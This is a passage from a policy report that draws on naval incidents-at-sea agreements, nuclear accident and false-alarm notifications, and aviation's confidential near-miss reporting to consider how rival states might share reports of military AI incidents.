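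Political crises affected the hospitality more than the talks. Before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport. In 1980 the Americans declined the lavish excursions outside Moscow. This annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation to Washington in 1981 saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger barred the American delegation from overnight trips outside Moscow. Winkler nevertheless describes the talks from 1981 to 1983 as cordial.

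The agreement also remained in force despite two deadly Soviet shootings. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer. Britain signed a similar agreement with Moscow in 1986, and in 1987 Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested a comparable forum for encounters on land and in territorial waters.

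The agreement's narrow subject probably helped it last. The airliner, the major and Afghanistan all fell outside it, and cancelling the reviews would have punished officers who had no part in any of these events. It would also have hurt American crews, who would still have met Soviet ships the next day. And because the agreement renewed automatically, no president had to approve it again when relations were bad.

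### Did it make the sea safer?

In 1985 Lehman said the frequency of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and ...". He headed the navy that ran the arrangement, so he was not a neutral witness. But he was also building a fleet of almost 600 ships to face the Soviet Union and had no obvious wish to flatter Moscow.

An annual count of incidents would be more precise than Lehman's impression, but it would depend heavily on what captains chose to report. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) told commanders that they were underreporting incidents with Russia, 50 years after the agreement required the exchange of such information. An encounter that commanders judged "safe and professional" under one set of criteria could still violate the agreement. Other incidents, such as a simulated attack from beyond visual range, left nothing to photograph.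 A fall in the count can therefore mean that crews behaved better, that they stopped recording incidents, or that fewer ships met. To account for the last possibility, a proper comparison would divide the incidents by the days the two fleets spent near each other.

The navy warned that underreporting "constrains our position" at the yearly consultations. It wanted more reports partly as evidence, so that it would not arrive with fewer documented incidents than the Russians.

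Even if the decline was real, the agreement may not have caused all of it. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, give three reasons the two countries reached the agreement. Both countries feared that an incident would escalate, they had begun to watch each other's forces in similar ways, and their relations were warming during détente. Warmer relations alone could have reduced the harassment.

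The years after 1979 help to separate these causes. Détente collapsed, yet Lehman still saw fewer incidents in 1985 than in the 1960s, which suggests that the rules and reviews had an effect. The case of the *Harlan County* is evidence against this, with eight alleged violations in just over two weeks, soon after relations had broken down. But the ship was watching an exercise in waters where the Soviets sheltered their missile submarines, and the Soviets might have treated it the same way even when relations were better. Most likely, détente was needed to start the agreement but mattered less for keeping it.

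The two navies remained vulnerable to each other after détente ended, which gave both a reason to keep the agreement. In March 1971 Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, then head of the US Navy, told a Senate committee that his fleet would lose a conventional war against the Soviet one. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) recounts his testimony alongside a later charge by the journalist Gregory Vistica that navy leaders had known all along that the Soviet fleet was a "paper tiger". The agreement did not depend on who was right, because even a weaker navy can ram a cruiser and force the cruiser's government to decide how to respond. Both navies followed each other's ships, so a rule that protected the ship under surveillance protected both. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* also stresses that the Soviet navy operated around the world, and uses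 the point to argue against copying the agreement with China.

Other governments with ships near the Soviet fleet apparently thought the rules were worth having. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed such agreements with Moscow. Turkey was the last to sign, in 2004.

The agreement did not prevent deliberate clashes over a point of principle. In February 1988 the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. They were asserting the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross such waters peacefully. Two Soviet warships warned them off and then bumped them on purpose, causing slight damage and no injuries. The 1972 rules covered only the high seas, so the Soviets, at least,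 thought they did not apply there. Better signals would not have helped, because each captain understood what the other was doing. The dispute ended in 1989, when the two governments agreed on how to interpret the law.

That June they also signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which grew out of Crowe's suggestion. It used the 1972 text as a model and covered accidental entry into the other side's territory, hazardous lasers and interference with command networks.

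Russian ships and aircraft resumed close approaches in the 2010s. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* lists fighters harassing the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic in April 2016 and a Russian frigate interfering with an American carrier group in the Mediterranean on 17 June. The two navies had held their yearly meeting in Moscow nine days earlier, on 8 June, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. A review can correct crews who go further than their superiors want, as Lehman's examples suggest, but it can do much less when the superiors want the harassment.

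Neither government is known to have withdrawn from the agreement. Delegations met in Moscow on its 49th anniversary, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the navy sent out its complaint about underreporting and still told commanders to prepare for the yearly consultations. It is less clear whether the delegations have met since then. Winkler did not expect them to toast the 50th anniversary, and he noted that the war could justify withdrawal, but he argued that the negotiators had written the agreement for such times.

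### What neither navy had to tell

Article VII covers incidents *between* the two sides' ships and aircraft. Each navy already had its own witnesses, radar plots and film of every such event, so the other side's report gave it a second account of something it had seen for itself.

Exchanging reports of incidents at sea was much easier than exchanging AI safety reports would be, because both sides had been present at the incidents. Under the US Navy's instruction, details of these encounters "do not merit classification" unless some operational aspect requires it. Each side had little to hide from people who had been a few hundred metres away. Each could also check the other's account against its own film, so the exchange required little trust.

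If an American destroyer's steering had failed off Virginia with no Soviet ship in sight, the agreement would not have required the US Navy to tell the Soviets. If the steering had failed next to a Soviet cruiser, the two navies would have discussed the collision or near-collision. The Americans could have blamed a mechanical fault without saying which part broke or how often it had broken before. The same method would suit the sinking of the weather buoy but not the earlier fault on the test range.

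The older rules of the sea do contain one small exception. Under the collision regulations, a ship that cannot manoeuvre as it should hoists two black balls by day or shows two red lights at night. The International Code of Signals also has a flag for a disabled ship that wants others to communicate with it. A warship that uses these signals admits to a malfunction, even to a nearby rival, because the alternative may be a collision. The other captain learns enough to keep clear, but not what caused the malfunction.

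### When nobody is on board

The words "manned" and "crew" in the agreement became a practical problem on 14 March 2023, when a Russian fighter brought down an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. The agreement did not cover the drone. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched it, and the United States then released video from the drone's camera showing the fighter's passes and a damaged propeller. This was the kind of evidence that the navy asks of its captains. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the day after the collision.

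A human pilot hit an uncrewed aircraft that was flying where its operators had sent it, so the collision was not an AI failure. Rules for uncrewed craft therefore have to address how people treat the craft as well as how the craft behave, and the existing texts cover both poorly.

Shugart, a former submarine officer, identifies gaps in later agreements between the United States and China that rest on similar rules. Those agreements tell crews not to shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its people, but a drone boat has nobody aboard. Blinding its sensors or jamming its control link could be more dangerous, and the agreements give no guidance on either. Jamming is a particular problem because it can cut off the operators who might otherwise stop the boat. Uncrewed craft may also be unable to communicate on the usual radio frequencies. The international collision regulations need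 changes too, because they assume a master on board. They need to define what a remote operator is responsible for and which lights, sounds and distress signals an uncrewed vessel should use.

Shugart sets out three ways to close the gaps. The United States could declare, alone or with like-minded countries, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. This would not require China's consent, though Beijing might suspect a trick. The two governments could instead amend the current texts slightly to cover uncrewed craft. Most ambitiously, they could negotiate new commitments, including areas where such craft would operate only unarmed.

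He prefers rules about behaviour that the other side can verify, which also worked for the navies in 1972. But he warns, based on scenario exercises, that such measures may fail in a full-blown crisis. He also suggests that drones could calm a crisis even if they make clashes more common, because a state can lose a drone without losing a life. The Black Sea collision fits that idea, since the United States did not retaliate with force and would probably have found restraint harder if a pilot had died.

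One of his proposals, a way for states to signal a loss of control, goes further than the 1972 agreement. An armed drone boat would use the signal as a ship that cannot steer uses two black balls, to warn others without having to reveal the cause. But a ship's crew can see that the rudder has jammed and hoist the signal. A drone boat that mistook a buoy for an attacker would not signal, because its software would detect no fault. Its operators would have to notice the error and send the warning from shore. If jamming or a broken link had caused the trouble, they might know less about what the boat was doing than the crew of a rival ship beside it.

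## How have rivals handled other accidents and false alarms?

Eight months before the two navies signed their agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other about certain failures inside their nuclear forces, including some that the other side could not have seen. Other governments later made similar promises about reactors and missiles. When something went wrong, the explanation often came days late, and sometimes only after a newspaper had reported the event or a foreign instrument had detected it.

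### What Washington and Moscow promised

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) is the text of a pact usually known as the Accidents Measures Agreement. Article 2 requires each government to tell the other immediately about an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could lead to war. Article 3 requires the same when missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if either could lead to war. Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will leave a country's own territory in the other's direction.

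Article 5 requires less for any other unexplained nuclear incident. Each side must act in a way that makes misunderstanding less likely, but it only "may" inform the other or ask for information. Urgent messages go over the leaders' hotline.

The government with the problem therefore decides whether the problem is serious enough to report. Officers who dismiss an alarm within minutes will rarely think it could have led to war, even if they launched aircraft that the rival can see. The agreement also provides only for notifications and does not require a later safety report explaining what went wrong.

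Outsiders may not know everything the two governments arranged. In September 1976 they signed a protocol on messages about possible nuclear detonations, which Americans code-named NUCFLASH. The protocol seems to have stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1987) provided for a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, a permanent office for routine messages between the two governments. The centers opened on 1 April 1988 with satellite links that carried text and graphics. Their main job is to send the notices that treaties require. The first notices covered missile launches. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications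 of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) added to earlier rules that had covered only some launches.

The centers are not supposed to manage crises. Their original list of required messages included the launch notices from the 1971 agreement but not the accident notices, which were still sent over the hotline. However, a safety report would fit well under a clause that lets either side send other messages as a gesture of goodwill. The messages stay confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. No public record shows that either government has used the clause to explain a malfunction in its own forces.

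In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents too, which is the closest existing use to a channel about software. But the purpose was to let one side ask about an attack that appeared to come from the other's territory, and in October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used the link to warn Moscow about interfering in the American election. Such messages are closer to accusations than to reports of one's own faults.

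### The NORAD alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. A test scenario had somehow entered the live warning display, which automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed in a secret memo to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites and radars that should have detected the missiles were working normally and had detected none. After a conference call, they declared the warning false in less than six minutes.

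Ten fighters still took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects the declassified papers and quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary. Gates wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned the alarm was false.

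The official timeline is open to question. According to the summary of another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

The cause was also unclear. Software under test had moved into the live display for reasons nobody understood, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and four months after the alarm he still did not know whether to blame a person, the computer or both. The United States could have sent Moscow a truthful notification in the first weeks after the alarm, but a safety report would have had to leave the cause open.

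Washington sent neither. The story leaked, and Moscow surely read about it in the American press, though the documents don't show whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alarm earlier. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought a message from Leonid Brezhnev. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance attached it to his report to Carter that evening (Vance (1979)).

Brezhnev asked what kind of mechanism could allow such an incident. He found it worse that, according to the reports, neither Carter nor Brown had heard about the alarm at the time, which meant to him that the world could come to the edge of disaster without American leaders knowing. He wrote that people were now blaming a computer, although humans had made the decisions. He wanted errors excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

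The United States probably had not broken the 1971 agreement. No weapon was in danger of exploding, the sensors had detected no object, and American officers thought they had the situation under control. But Brezhnev's private message asking how the computer near-miss could have happened was close to the request for information that Article 5 allows.

Carter's officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's letter was sincere. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, noticed that the Soviet news agency was making the same points in public. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, he called the letter the start of a propaganda campaign and recommended a sharp reply. NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and Odom feared that Moscow would use the alarm to turn Europeans against them. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser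 on Soviet affairs, did not think Americans could blame the Soviets for worrying. He pointed out that false alerts were not rare, and his own side's complacency about them made him uneasy.

Odom's suspicion was reasonable, since the Soviets did want to stop the missiles. But Brezhnev's question could be fair even if it was also useful propaganda. A factual answer would have addressed his concern if it was sincere, and otherwise undermined his campaign.

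In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told American diplomats to explain to NATO governments that test data had gone out by mistake and that commanders had identified it as false. The telegram also attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan has since shown that there was no such alert.

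Moscow received its reply on 4 December, six days after that telegram and 25 days after the alarm. A mid-level State Department official handed it to a Soviet diplomat. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Vance had reportedly approved this version by accident and disliked it, but did not want to reopen the matter. The Soviets answered that they had not wanted a quarrel and that the reply was unsatisfactory.

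Brezhnev had not told Washington about his own side's false alarms either. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not warned his superiors, and the computer reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, recounts that the army command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed.

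This failure came 22 months before NORAD's and was nearly the same, with practice data reaching a live warning network. A one-paragraph safety report could have prompted NORAD to ask whether its own test computer could do the same. NORAD's staff had already recognised the danger and asked for a separate test system, but were refused the money. A foreign warning might have helped them get the funding, or it might have been set aside as their own was.

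After the alarm, Brown barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first coordinating and giving warning. In June 1980 a different fault, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip, twice filled NORAD's routine messages with false reports of missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Dobrynin asked about it, and Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, assured him that human judgement would prevent a war. Congress disclosed more in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), an unclassified investigation that the Soviet embassy could read.

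### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Chernobyl posed a different problem because its fallout crossed borders. The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms because they had picked up contamination outside. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and at first got none. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

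The Soviet Union had no binding duty to report the Chernobyl accident sooner. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued only voluntary guidelines on such accidents the year before. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, only five months after Chernobyl.

A state that has joined the convention must "forthwith" notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that an accident may affect. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident, then the likely course of events and, as far as it knows, the cause. It must also keep a contact point open around the clock. This goes further than the 1971 agreement, but the purpose is still practical, because neighbours need the information to decide whether to keep children indoors or destroy milk.

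The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident compromises on military accidents. Its duty to report applies to any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, so it can include one that drives a submarine. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons, but Article 3 allows states to report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report accidents with weapons. The duty begins only when radiation has crossed a border, or may cross one, in amounts that matter for safety, so states do not have to report a reactor that almost melts down but does not.

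Russia released details gradually after an explosion at a naval test range on the White Sea, an accident below that threshold. On 8 August 2019 the defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled engine had blown up and that radiation was normal. Two days later Rosatom, the state nuclear company, acknowledged that five of its staff had died while working on a nuclear power source. American officials later concluded that a reactor had been involved. Little radiation seems to have reached other countries, so Russia could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone.

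The Soviet Union eventually provided something like a safety report on Chernobyl. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov spent hours describing the accident to foreign experts, who were impressed by the detail. The account put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 an IAEA advisory group revised its own findings and gave far more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase its power when operators tried to shut it down. The Soviet report was useful, but it was wrong about how much the design contributed, a point that reflected badly on the Soviet state.

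### A notice that stopped on the way

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it and, by all indications, raised an alarm. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders.

Podvig doubts that he did. No knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials only demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. Even if the leaders did confer, their next step would have been to switch on the communications that carry a launch order, not to launch, and nobody claims that they took that step.

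Norway had announced the launch and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. The announcement most likely never reached the radar crew, and perhaps not their command centre either. The rocket was also much larger than earlier ones from the same site, so the crew's experience would have misled them. Norway changed its notification procedure afterwards.

The sender had hidden nothing and had done more than most governments of the period. A message to a foreign ministry helps only if somebody there knows which radar operator needs it. Similarly, a state that lost control of a drone boat could tell a rival's government, and the rival's nearest destroyer could still shoot at the boat.

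The United States and Russia tried a more direct method at the end of 1999, when both feared that the year-2000 computer bug might cause false alarms. For a few weeks, Russian and American officers sat together in Colorado Springs and watched the same missile-warning data. The two governments agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never did.

### India's stray missile

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile was launched without orders, crossed into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The flight lasted about seven minutes.

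Pakistan's military described the intrusion at a press conference the following evening. India's defence ministry did not say until 11 March, two days after the launch, that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused a missile to be fired by accident. It called the event deeply regrettable.

Indian officers could have used the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations that night, which would have been better than a press release. In a memorandum signed at Lahore in 1999, both governments had agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording is close to that of the 1971 agreement and leaves a similar loophole, because India could say that a missile without a nuclear warhead created no such risk. A separate 2005 agreement requires notice of missile tests, but it covers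 only planned launches of ballistic missiles.

The Indian crew knew at once that a missile had left its launcher, but India took two days to admit it. It may have needed the time to establish the cause or to decide how to admit the error, and it has not said which. India could have called Pakistan that evening to say that the launch was an accident, the missile was unarmed and no other would follow. Pakistani commanders had to work this out for themselves, and they did so calmly, perhaps because there was only one missile and no crisis at the time.

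Pakistan proposed a joint investigation, but India investigated alone. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, though it had earlier blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan learned the most useful detail from a lawsuit brought by one of the officers. According to Indian newspapers, the air force said in its court filings that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached.

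### Calls to Beijing

The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the United States and China provides for yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air, with special meetings when needed. It was modelled loosely on the yearly review in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but it contained no rules for captains. In November 2014 the two defence ministries added two memoranda that are not legally binding. One provides for voluntary notice of major military activities, and the other sets out rules of behaviour for encounters between ships. A 2015 annex extended those rules to aircraft.

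These arrangements help with ordinary encounters, but in emergencies the problem has been getting the other side to answer. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Elmgren and Koh note that calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered. Presidents Clinton and Jiang did not speak until a week later.

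In June an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing with an explanation that resembled a safety report. The planners had wanted to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but used a faulty method to find its address. The databases that should have shown the error had the embassy in the wrong place, and no later check caught the mistake. China rejected the account as unconvincing. The strike on the school in Minab, 27 years later, also involved a target database that nobody had corrected.

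On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. American calls again went unanswered, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The two sides did hold a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September, so this slower channel still worked after the calls had failed.

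In 2008 the United States and China agreed to set up the Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries. Elmgren and Koh report that calls require 48 hours' notice. That leaves time to choose speakers and get political approval, which suits a scheduled talk between ministers, but it is too slow for an alarm like the one at NORAD, which by Brown's account was dismissed in less than six minutes.

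In February 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across North America. Beijing said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course, while Washington called it a spying device. If the Chinese explanation was even partly true, China had lost control of the craft and could have told the United States days before it appeared over Montana. China gave its explanation only after the Pentagon had made the balloon public, so a shorter notice period would not have solved the problem. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart that day, and China declined.

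China had also left the link unused around Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. It did not formally suspend the link, but it cancelled other military talks in protest, including those under the 1998 agreement, which resumed in April 2024. Beijing refuses to talk as a way of showing displeasure. The refusal makes American officials fear that an accident could get out of hand, and Beijing may refuse partly because it has that effect.

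Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run a channel for AI incidents, because military channels may be especially sensitive to political shocks. Their examples only partly support this, since the calls that China ignored in 1999 and 2001 went over the line between the capitals, which was not a military channel. Elmgren and Koh also want both sides to use the channel for routine messages between emergencies, and the naval record supports that idea better.

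### Secrecy, bureaucracy and choice

Secrecy best explains why the Soviets said nothing about their false alarms or, for the first two days, about Chernobyl. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported several American missiles because their software had misread difficult lighting, much as the imaginary patrol boat misread a buoy in low sun. Moscow set up a high-level investigation and told the Americans nothing. The United States had not volunteered its NORAD alarm either, but its freer press soon exposed it.

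The Norwegian notice and the NORAD staff's request for a separate test computer both got lost in bureaucracy. The Defense Telephone Link's notice period is also a bureaucratic obstacle, though either government could remove it.

Washington's insulting answer to Brezhnev was a political choice by people who knew the facts. China probably also chose not to answer calls, at least in 2023. India's delay is harder to explain, because embarrassment, caution and a slow approval process would all look the same from outside. Better equipment would have changed little in most of these cases, since nearly all the governments already had telephones.

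| Case | Duty to notify | What the government said | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD alarm, 1979 | Doubtful under the 1971 agreement | To allies, a short account of the cause; to Moscow, that its forces were under reliable control | 25 days, after Brezhnev had asked | Moscow found the reply unsatisfactory; a different fault caused new alarms in 1980 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | None that was binding | A few sentences on television, then a long technical account | Almost 68 hours; four months for the technical account | A new convention within five months |
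| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Routine launch notice | Launch plans and danger areas | None | The radar crew probably never saw the notice; Norway changed its procedure |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | No specific duty | An apology, then an account of the targeting errors | A week until the presidents spoke; almost six weeks for the full account | China rejected the explanation |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Consultation, but no urgent notice | Each side publicly blamed the other | Special meeting after five months | China released the crew after 11 days |
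| BrahMos launch, 2022 | Arguable under the 1999 memorandum | Accidental firing after a technical malfunction | About two days | Pakistan did not retaliate; India refused a joint inquiry |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | No specific bilateral duty | A civilian airship had drifted off course | About six days after it entered US airspace | The United States shot it down; China declined the call |

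## How do aviation and nuclear power get operators to report mistakes?

Several governments in the cases above knew that their own systems had failed and kept quiet. A pilot who has flown too low can also keep quiet, and often nobody else knows about the mistake. Yet in June 2026 American pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew submitted 11,992 reports of errors and hazards. Nuclear operators exchange similar reports across borders, even between countries that aim missiles at each other. Both industries set up these arrangements after disasters that had followed similar near-misses.

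### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and had narrowly missed the mountain. They realised their error only after landing. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that they reported it to United's new reporting programme and that United warned its own pilots, but there was no method for warning pilots at other airlines.

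The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national incident-reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported a covered incident within five days. But the FAA soon recognised that few pilots would want to report mistakes to the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's researchers also wanted the data because they studied how people make mistakes with machines.

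The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Linda Connell, who later directed it, told the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) that the rules built trust by naming NASA as the recipient of reports, rather than just "a third party". AOPA also says that NASA had already begun work on an anonymous system modelled on a military one, so the idea now being proposed for the armed forces came partly from them.

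### From the cockpit to an alert

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's newsletter, prints a typical report. A private pilot flying up the California coast called controllers at least four times and got no answer. The pilot descended to pass under the restricted airspace around Monterey, turned east to stay near land, and flew half a mile inside the zone for about a minute. A radar record would have shown the incursion, but the pilot also reported losing track of the airspace while flying by hand, and said that radio reception on that stretch had been poor for years. The pilot proposed a relay on a ridge south of Carmel.

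A pilot who violates a rule has ten days to file a report with NASA, starting from the violation or from when the pilot knew or should have known of it. The form has a strip at the top with the pilot's name and address. NASA stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so the pilot has the only proof of who wrote the report.

NASA will not give the report to the FAA, and the FAA may not use it as evidence in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the flight from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) limits this waiver to inadvertent violations that reveal no lack of competence, and to pilots whom the FAA has not found in violation during the previous five years.

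Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA forwards them, with names, to the FAA and to the accident investigators or the Justice Department. Aviation calls most of the other reported events "incidents", but nearly all of them would count as near-misses or hazards in the terms this report uses for military AI.

In the first three months, the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether someone had filed a report that could earn a waiver, and NASA had a matching report in 16 cases. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) concluded in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* that the promised waiver had at most a small effect on enforcement.

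Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA hires retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots, and bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. They flag urgent hazards and group reports of the same event. They can phone the sender with questions until the strip goes back. Staff then *de-identify* the reports, removing details that show who made them or whom they concern. For reports selected for full analysis, staff classify the event, add the report to a public database and destroy the original. Fewer than a fifth of all reports reach this stage, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

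De-identification does not always remove place names. In the same newsletter, NASA masks the airports as "ZZZ" in an account of a government pilot whose Cessna passed within about 500 feet of a Boeing 747. The Monterey report keeps its place names and would be nearly useless without them, because it proposes a relay on a particular ridge. NASA can leave them in because so many pilots fly along that coast that the location does not identify the reporter.

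If a report points to a danger that somebody could fix, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it cannot order a repair. Of the first 130 alerts, 108 had received a reply by August 1976. In 70 of those cases, the recipients were acting on the problem or had already done so, and in 19 of the 70 they had started before the alert arrived. Another 27 replies led to nothing because the information was insufficient or wrong, or because there was no problem. By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

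In one case, pilots flying near Las Vegas reported that reflections from Ivanpah, a new solar power plant in the California desert, left them briefly unable to see. NASA issued an alert. Sandia, a federal laboratory, studied the plant and found that mirrors in their standby position could leave after-images in the eyes of observers six miles away, according to PBS SoCal's *Federal Study Confirms Aviation Glare Hazard From Solar Project*. Charts now mark the plant, and its operators changed how they arrange the mirrors. NASA's *40 Years of Safer Aviation Through Reporting* credits the pilots' reports with contributing to both changes.

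A few complaints about one place were enough to show engineers where to measure, so the pilots didn't need to know which mirrors caused the glare or how strong it was. The measurements matter because NASA does not verify the reports it receives.

### More reports, or more mistakes?

Like the navies' counts of incidents at sea, the report totals depend on what people choose to report, so they cannot show how often pilots make a given mistake. Suppose pilots stray into restricted airspace 1,000 times in a year and report a tenth of these cases. The next year they stray 700 times, but they trust the system more and report a fifth. Reports rise from 100 to 140 even though pilots stray less often.

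Because of this ambiguity, people can interpret either a rise or a fall in reports as good news. NASA treated a surge in 2023 as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Its intake had dropped to about 66,000 reports in 2020, when the pandemic kept many aircraft on the ground, and reached 106,000 in 2023, so part of the surge came from traffic returning. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for business aviation, took a fall in 2025 as an encouraging sign that its members' remedies were working. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Foundation also promises to check whether people had simply tired of reporting.

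Trust affects what people report as well as how much. A column in Flying magazine describes pilots receiving FAA warning letters for small deviations that they would once have shrugged off. In response, their union advised members to report even the most trivial deviations before the regulator could act. The columnist expects this to produce anxious pilots and many pointless reports. A harsher policy could thus increase the number of reports while making the useful ones harder to find.

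A large amount of data can also go unread. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that in a little over three years, airliners and helicopters near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times. Those counts came from flight records, so they did not depend on anyone's willingness to report mistakes. After the collision, the FAA searched its data for similar places and changed the rules at Las Vegas. Fortune reports that collision alerts there fell by 30 per cent in the first three weeks.

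For the same reason, if a rival state files ten military AI reports and one's own state files two, the counts do not show whose systems fail more often. A state that reports honestly will look worse than one that withholds reports, at least to readers who compare the totals. ASRS avoids much of this problem because NASA does not rank pilots.

### After a crash

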